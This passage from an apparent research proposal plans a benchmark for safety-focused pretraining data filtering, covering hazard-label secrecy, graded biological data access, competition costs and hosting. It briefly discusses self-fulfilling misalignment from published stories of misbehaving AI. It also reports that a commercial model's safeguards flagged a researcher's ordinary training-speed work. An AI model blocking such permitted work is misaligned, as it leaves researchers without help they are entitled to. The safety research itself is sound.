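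The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after the team used an unlearning method to remove the knowledge. This is good but imprecise evidence that harmless questions can stand in for closely related dangerous ones, because a score on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4 points.

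Li and colleagues published the rest because they think private tests limit research into measuring and reducing misuse. Marshall and colleagues, whose questions are direct requests for dangerous information, share theirs only with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also keep a hidden set to detect leaks. A data benchmark can use public questions like WMDP's for development and sealed ones for the ranking.

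### Graded access to biological data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for a similar problem in biosecurity. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 includes ordinary sequences from viruses that infect animals and plants, and providers would log who uses them. Level 4 includes measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily. Researchers would be screened before using Level 4 data and would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own programs and can take out only results that someone has checked.

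The case for restricting biological data is that they are expensive to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that producing them still takes money and expertise, while computing power and programming help are now easy to get. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million, whereas the database it learned from cost about $12 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering out some virus families mainly weakened a model on those families, which suggests that an attacker can't easily substitute other data. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controls on data could make it safer to release model weights, because attackers would have less to fine-tune on. Data already on the open web can't be recalled (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

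Supporters of openness argue that shared data speed up discovery and let others check results. Bloomfield and colleagues agree, and want open access to remain the default. They report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that appealing is hard. The scheme they propose would therefore have deadlines, a right of appeal and an independent board to write the rules. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of what such rules would have done early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials would have to recognise the outbreak first.

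No government appears to have adopted the levels. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data. Axios contrasts their position with the Trump administration's push for faster AI development, which includes a plan to train AI on very large scientific datasets. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up the board, and suggest that the NIH write initial rules if Congress is slow to act.

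Even if a government adopted the scheme, it would not determine what a benchmark may publish. The scheme covers only newly created data, so it would not apply to an existing web pool. Hazard labels would be new data, but the scheme's levels describe sequences and laboratory measurements, not labels on web pages.

### Three ways to run the competition

The organisers could use a harmless subject and publish everything, run entrants' filters themselves without revealing the labels, or share the labels with approved teams.

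| | Harmless stand-in | Hosted service | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants see | Everything | The pool and their scores | Everything, under an agreement |
| Who can repeat a result | Anyone | Only the organisers | Approved teams |
| Main loss of validity | Results may not apply to a real hazard | Outsiders can't find errors in the labels | Few entrants, mostly from established institutions |
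| Main security risk | Very small | A filter that smuggles out labels | An approved team that leaks the data |

#### Do results on a stand-in carry over?

Researchers have already filtered out medicine, Spanish and the programming language Lisp as stand-ins. Roland and colleagues' results followed the same trend for Lisp as for cybersecurity and nuclear physics, so broad trends may well carry over. It is less certain that the best filter for one subject is also the best for another.

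One reason for doubt is that hazardous text is much rarer than medical text. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the target pages and wrongly flags 2% of all others. If a share π of pages belongs to the target subject, the share of flagged pages that really belong to it is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.02(1 − π)).

If π is 18%, roughly the share of medical pages in Rathi and Radford's data, 91% of flagged pages would be flagged correctly, but this falls to 19% if π is 0.5%. A filter that looks precise on medicine could therefore remove mostly harmless text when it targets weapons. The organisers should choose a stand-in topic about as rare as the real hazard, such as one small branch of medicine, with closely related topics that the filter has to keep.

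Medical text is also easier to find than dangerous text, so a medical stand-in can't show how hard it would be for an attacker to collect dangerous text. Nor can it predict results for dispositions if O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works better on precise facts than on dispositions.

The organisers could test the stand-in by running the same ten filtering methods on it and on a real hazard, then comparing the rankings. Ten methods would give only a rough answer, since a measured rank correlation of 0.8 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

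#### What hosting would require

A hosted service would work like a trusted research environment. Entrants would submit a program, and the organisers would run it on the pool without an internet connection, train the model and return its scores. Health researchers in England already use one, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that existing examples do not include large AI training runs.

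The service must not report how well a filter agrees with the hidden labels. An entrant could flag a single page, see whether the agreement went up or down, and so learn that page's label. Scores from a trained model reveal much less, and each one requires a full training run.

Hosting also gives each team a reason to assemble its own collection of weapons text, because building a filter for such text requires examples and the organisers may provide none. The organisers could instead accept a general method and train the classifier on hidden examples inside the service, but entrants could not then see why their filter failed, which would slow honest work.

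#### How much vetting is enough?

Existing processes for requesting access vary. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has a request form for the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Applicants must give names, affiliations and collaborators, and may not share the data beyond that group. They are told to expect the data within 24 hours. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, for work with restricted biological sequences, allows up to 30 days for review. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe their work and how they plan to use the company's models.

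Marshall and colleagues warn that people can share or fake credentials, and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of teams. If each team has an independent 1% chance of leaking the labels, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 teams and 33% with 40. Hidden markers in each team's copy could show which team leaked the labels, but could not undo the leak.

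The best arrangement is to run the main competition on a public stand-in for a hazard, then test the finalists' methods on a real hazard through a hosted service. Only a few outside experts, who check the hidden labels, would then need vetted access. Most of the research would stay reproducible, and the final ranking would still include evidence about a real hazard.

### Publishing tests and stories about misbehaving AI

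The disposition track's scenarios and documents would hardly help an attacker, but other developers might scrape them from the web and train on them by accident. If Tice and colleagues are right about self-fulfilling misalignment, publishing billions of tokens about harmful AI systems could make later models behave worse.

Published harmful documents would probably make up a small share of any one model's training data. One copy of Tice and colleagues' set would be about 0.09% of a training run the size of Olmo 3's, though copies on several websites would raise that share. The effect on the model could also be good or bad, as their post-training results showed.

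The benchmark's own comparisons have some protection from contamination, because DCLM-Pool contains only text gathered before 2023 and so can't include tests written later. Contamination could still get in through text that entrants add, or through rewriting models trained after the tests came out. If the organisers replace the pool with a newer one, they would have to search the new pool for their own material.

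The benchmark's designers should publish a few example scenarios and keep the rest private. They could release harmful documents as encrypted files, with a password that people can read but web crawlers are unlikely to use. Each document should also contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove the document. The canary string works only if developers look for it and nobody reposts the text without it.

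Documents about well-behaved AI systems need less protection, because accidental training on them might help. But if they became common on the web, a reference model trained on a newer pool would already have learned from them. Adding more would then appear to have less effect than it did in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

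## What it would cost, and who would run and enter it

If organisers run entrants' filters themselves to protect the hazard labels, they also have to pay for the training. Chip time for a round of ten entries would cost roughly $300,000 to $1.2 million, depending mainly on how much of each model's training they repeat.

### The price of one entry

Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 H100 hours for each of their main models, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. At $4 per hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed, each model would cost about $80,000.

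Current prices are both above and below $4 per hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 per hour on November 28, and at that price the same run would cost $59,000. It would cost $90,000 at the $4.50 that the cloud company Nebius has charged since October (TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). The rise to $4.50 was Nebius's second in three months, though it offers discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months (KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). Because prices are changing this fast, organisers should ask funders for chip hours instead of a fixed sum.

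More efficient code might also save up to $22,000 per model. At the speed of DataComp-LM's 7B-2x scale, training on 550 billion tokens would take about 14,500 hours. Tice and colleagues' training was slower, probably in part because their midtraining used much longer passages.

Post-training and attacks add less than a tenth to the cost of a full run. Tice and colleagues' post-training would take about 150 hours, judging by its token count, so running the general and targeted recipes with three random seeds each would take 900 hours. The shortened search over eight fine-tuning attacks takes about 520 hours, or 1,040 if organisers attack each model both before and after post-training. With both rounds of attacks, the total is 1,940 hours, or $7,800. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning recipe would add a further cost that depends on how long the organisers run it.

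### Three designs for a round of ten entries

A round needs at least 12 models: the ten entries, the reference model and a control with random deletions. The organisers could train them in three ways.

- **Full runs:** they train every model once from scratch on 550 billion tokens.
- **Midtraining only:** they pretrain one model and use it as the starting point for all 12. Entrants change only the last 50 billion tokens, so each run takes about 1,800 hours and the organisers can afford three per model.
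- **Qualifying round:** they train all 12 models three times at DataComp-LM's 1B-1x scale, which takes 240 hours per run. The three best entries, the reference model and the control then get one full run each.

| Design | H100 hours | Cost at $2.95 | Cost at $4 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full runs | 263,000 | $777,000 | $1,053,000 | $1,185,000 |
| Midtraining only | 106,000 | $314,000 | $425,000 | $478,000 |
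| Qualifying round | 118,000 | $349,000 | $473,000 | $533,000 |

The totals include post-training and attacks for all the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but only knowledge and ability tests for the qualifying round. The full set of post-training runs and attacks would take about 390 hours for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, more than pretraining it would.

The table leaves out the costs of salaries, storage and test questions. If a sealed set of questions cost as much as WMDP's datasets and tests, it would add more than $200,000, which is nearly half the computing cost of either of the two cheaper designs.

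Midtraining alone is a reasonable test for entrants who add documents about good behaviour, since adding them late achieved most of the benefit in Tice and colleagues' study. The organisers could also start from the public Deep Ignorance checkpoint, as that study did, which would save about $73,000. But this design is a poor test of filters for hazardous knowledge, because the model may have learned much of that knowledge before the entrant's filter is applied. Pretraining the shared model on filtered text would partly solve this, but entrants would then compete only on filtering the midtraining text, and the differences between them would probably be smaller.

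### Testing whether small models can choose the finalists

The qualifying round saves money only if results from small models identify the right finalists. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest they may not, since only the two largest models got significantly worse at predicting viral mutations. Widening the filter also made more difference in larger models, so a ranking based on small ones could place broad filters too low.

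A pilot could test this in three steps.

1. **Find out how much the reference model would know.** O'Brien and colleagues published checkpoints saved during training. Testing their unfiltered model after about 138 billion tokens would give a rough idea of what a 7B-1x model would know, at almost no cost. If it already scored well above chance, the organisers could use 7B-1x for their full runs. Each would then cost $14,800 instead of $80,000, and the first design would cost about $271,000.
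2. **Measure the variation between runs.** The organisers would train the reference model ten times at 1B-1x with different seeds, for $9,600. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate. With ten, it is unlikely to be twice as large.
3. **Compare rankings at two scales.** They would train ten interventions three times each at 1B-1x and once each at 7B-1x, for about $177,000. The ten should include narrow and broad filters.

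If the reference model learns too little at 1B-1x, the organisers could move the small-scale runs to 1B-5x, which trains a model of the same size on five times as many tokens. Each run would then cost $4,800 instead of $960.

A sensible rule would be to use the small scale only if the three best interventions at 7B-1x all rank in the top five there. If the small-scale ranking were random, this would happen about 8% of the time. Passing this test would justify using the small scale to eliminate the bottom half of the entries, but not to choose the top three. Sending five entries to the final instead of three would add about $176,000 to the cost of the third design.

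### How many runs each entry needs

Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of s points, and two entries truly differ by d points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d² ≈ 16 s² / d²

runs of each entry. The table gives n, rounded up.

| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point difference | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
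|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points | 64 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 points | 256 | 64 | 11 | 3 |

The first row is close to the highest variation that *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* found on ability tests. It is unknown which row applies to safety scores, because neither Tice and colleagues nor Maiwald and colleagues repeated their runs. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, so the lower rows may overstate the variation.

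One run per entry is enough to detect large effects. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, Tice and colleagues' best main model beat the reference model by 25 points after post-training, which would be convincing even if the standard deviation across runs were 4 points. But adding good examples throughout training beat adding them in an extra stage at the end by only 2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, confirming that difference would take 16 runs of each version, and the runs of the version trained throughout would cost about $1.3 million. The organisers should declare a tie when the difference is this small.

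Repeating only the midtraining is much cheaper, but it underestimates the variation because all the runs start from the same pretrained model and share any chance effects of its pretraining.

### How many teams would enter

BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, shows that academics will enter a pretraining contest if it is cheap. Its first round drew 31 papers and 162 models, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). All the participants came from universities or independent research institutions in 16 countries.

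That turnout is a poor guide to how many teams would enter a contest between much larger models. A typical BabyLM model has one or two hundred million parameters and trains on at most 100 million words, repeated up to ten times under the current rules. That takes roughly an hour on one H100. DataComp-LM is closer in compute, with runs of up to 7,300 H100 hours, but its launch paper was published too early to report how many outside teams entered. The organisers may also have a lot of work to do before launch, since Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments for DataComp-LM.

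BabyLM's organisers also found that entries using more computation tended to score higher in 2024, so the following year they limited how much text a model could process, counting repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that computation and performance were not completely correlated under that limit. Richer teams can still afford more trial runs, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* acknowledges. They would have the same advantage in a safety benchmark, even if the organisers paid for every official run.

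Extra tracks can also leave a contest with too few entries. Only three teams entered BabyLM's track for images and text in 2024, and none beat the organisers' baselines, so *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) names no winner for it. In 2026 the organisers merged that track and the interaction track into the main ones, partly because too few teams had entered.

Ten entries across the five tracks proposed earlier would be only two per track. The first round should therefore have just two tracks, removal and addition, which cover the interventions with the best evidence so far. Each track would need its own control, which would add one model to the budget above.

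Academics would mainly gain access to computation. A finalist would receive a training run worth $80,000, with a matched reference model that few university groups could afford to train. Academics also need something to publish, even if they lose. BabyLM handles this well by judging competition papers mainly on technical soundness. It expects to reject only those with unjustified claims, serious errors, too little detail to replicate, or minimal effort. A safety benchmark could use the same rule, which would also encourage teams to report filters that failed. Work on the harmless stand-in will be easier to publish than work on a real hazard, where the labels and removed pages stay private.

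### Who could host it and who would pay

A government institute is the natural host for the final because it can hold sealed questions and work with hazardous material. The UK AI Security Institute has the most relevant experience. Its staff helped write Deep Ignorance and the studies by Tice and colleagues and by Maiwald and colleagues. These same people might want to enter, which would create a conflict of interest, so the institute would have to keep its own researchers out of the ranking, or at least away from the sealed tests.

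A non-profit laboratory such as EleutherAI or Geodesic Research could start fastest, because both already have the training code and models that could serve as a first reference. But both are also likely to enter the benchmark themselves, and they have had trouble getting enough compute for their own research.

A university consortium would be the most neutral host and could recruit entrants through its own networks. DataComp-LM had authors from 23 universities, companies and research institutes, and BabyLM's organisers, mostly academics, have kept it going for four years. But a consortium would find it harder to guard hazardous text, because its members would need to agree on who may see it and where to store it.

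The best arrangement would divide the work, with a consortium running the public competition on the stand-in and a government institute testing the finalists.

Public supercomputers are the most likely source of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues used Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates with UK government funding. Tice and colleagues also used Isambard and thank Cambridge Inference for computing support. EuroHPC JU gave supercomputer time to the newest DataComp benchmark. A grant of 120,000 chip hours would cover the computing for either of the cheaper designs, but the organisers would still need money for staff and test questions.

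If entrants paid for their own training, as in DataComp-LM, the organisers would need far less money. But the contest would favour companies and well-funded laboratories, and the organisers would have to check that each team had followed the recipe. A compromise is for teams to pay for their own small-scale development and the organisers to pay for the official runs.

### What has held researchers back

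A shortage of computing power has already delayed this kind of work. O'Brien said in early 2026 that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with model size, but lacked the computing power. He hoped they could begin that year, though perhaps not until the second half. Other teams have since studied part of this question, but their language models had at most 5 billion parameters, and they did not test filters for biological threats.

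Restrictions on commercial AI models are a newer obstacle. O'Brien reported in 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had begun to flag some of his pretraining work. He had no trouble using it to launch and monitor training runs. The safeguards flagged ambitious attempts to speed up the training system, especially analysis of detailed records of how the chips spent their time. He could switch to Claude Opus, a less capable model, but did not yet know how much that would slow him down.

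These restrictions affect the work that could bring a full run closer to 14,500 hours. The organisers could reduce the effect by tuning the training code once, before the competition opens, and giving the tuned code to every team. They could also ask AI companies to exempt named staff. Entrants would be less affected because the fixed recipe leaves them no training code to change, but building a filter that runs quickly over trillions of tokens may involve similar engineering.
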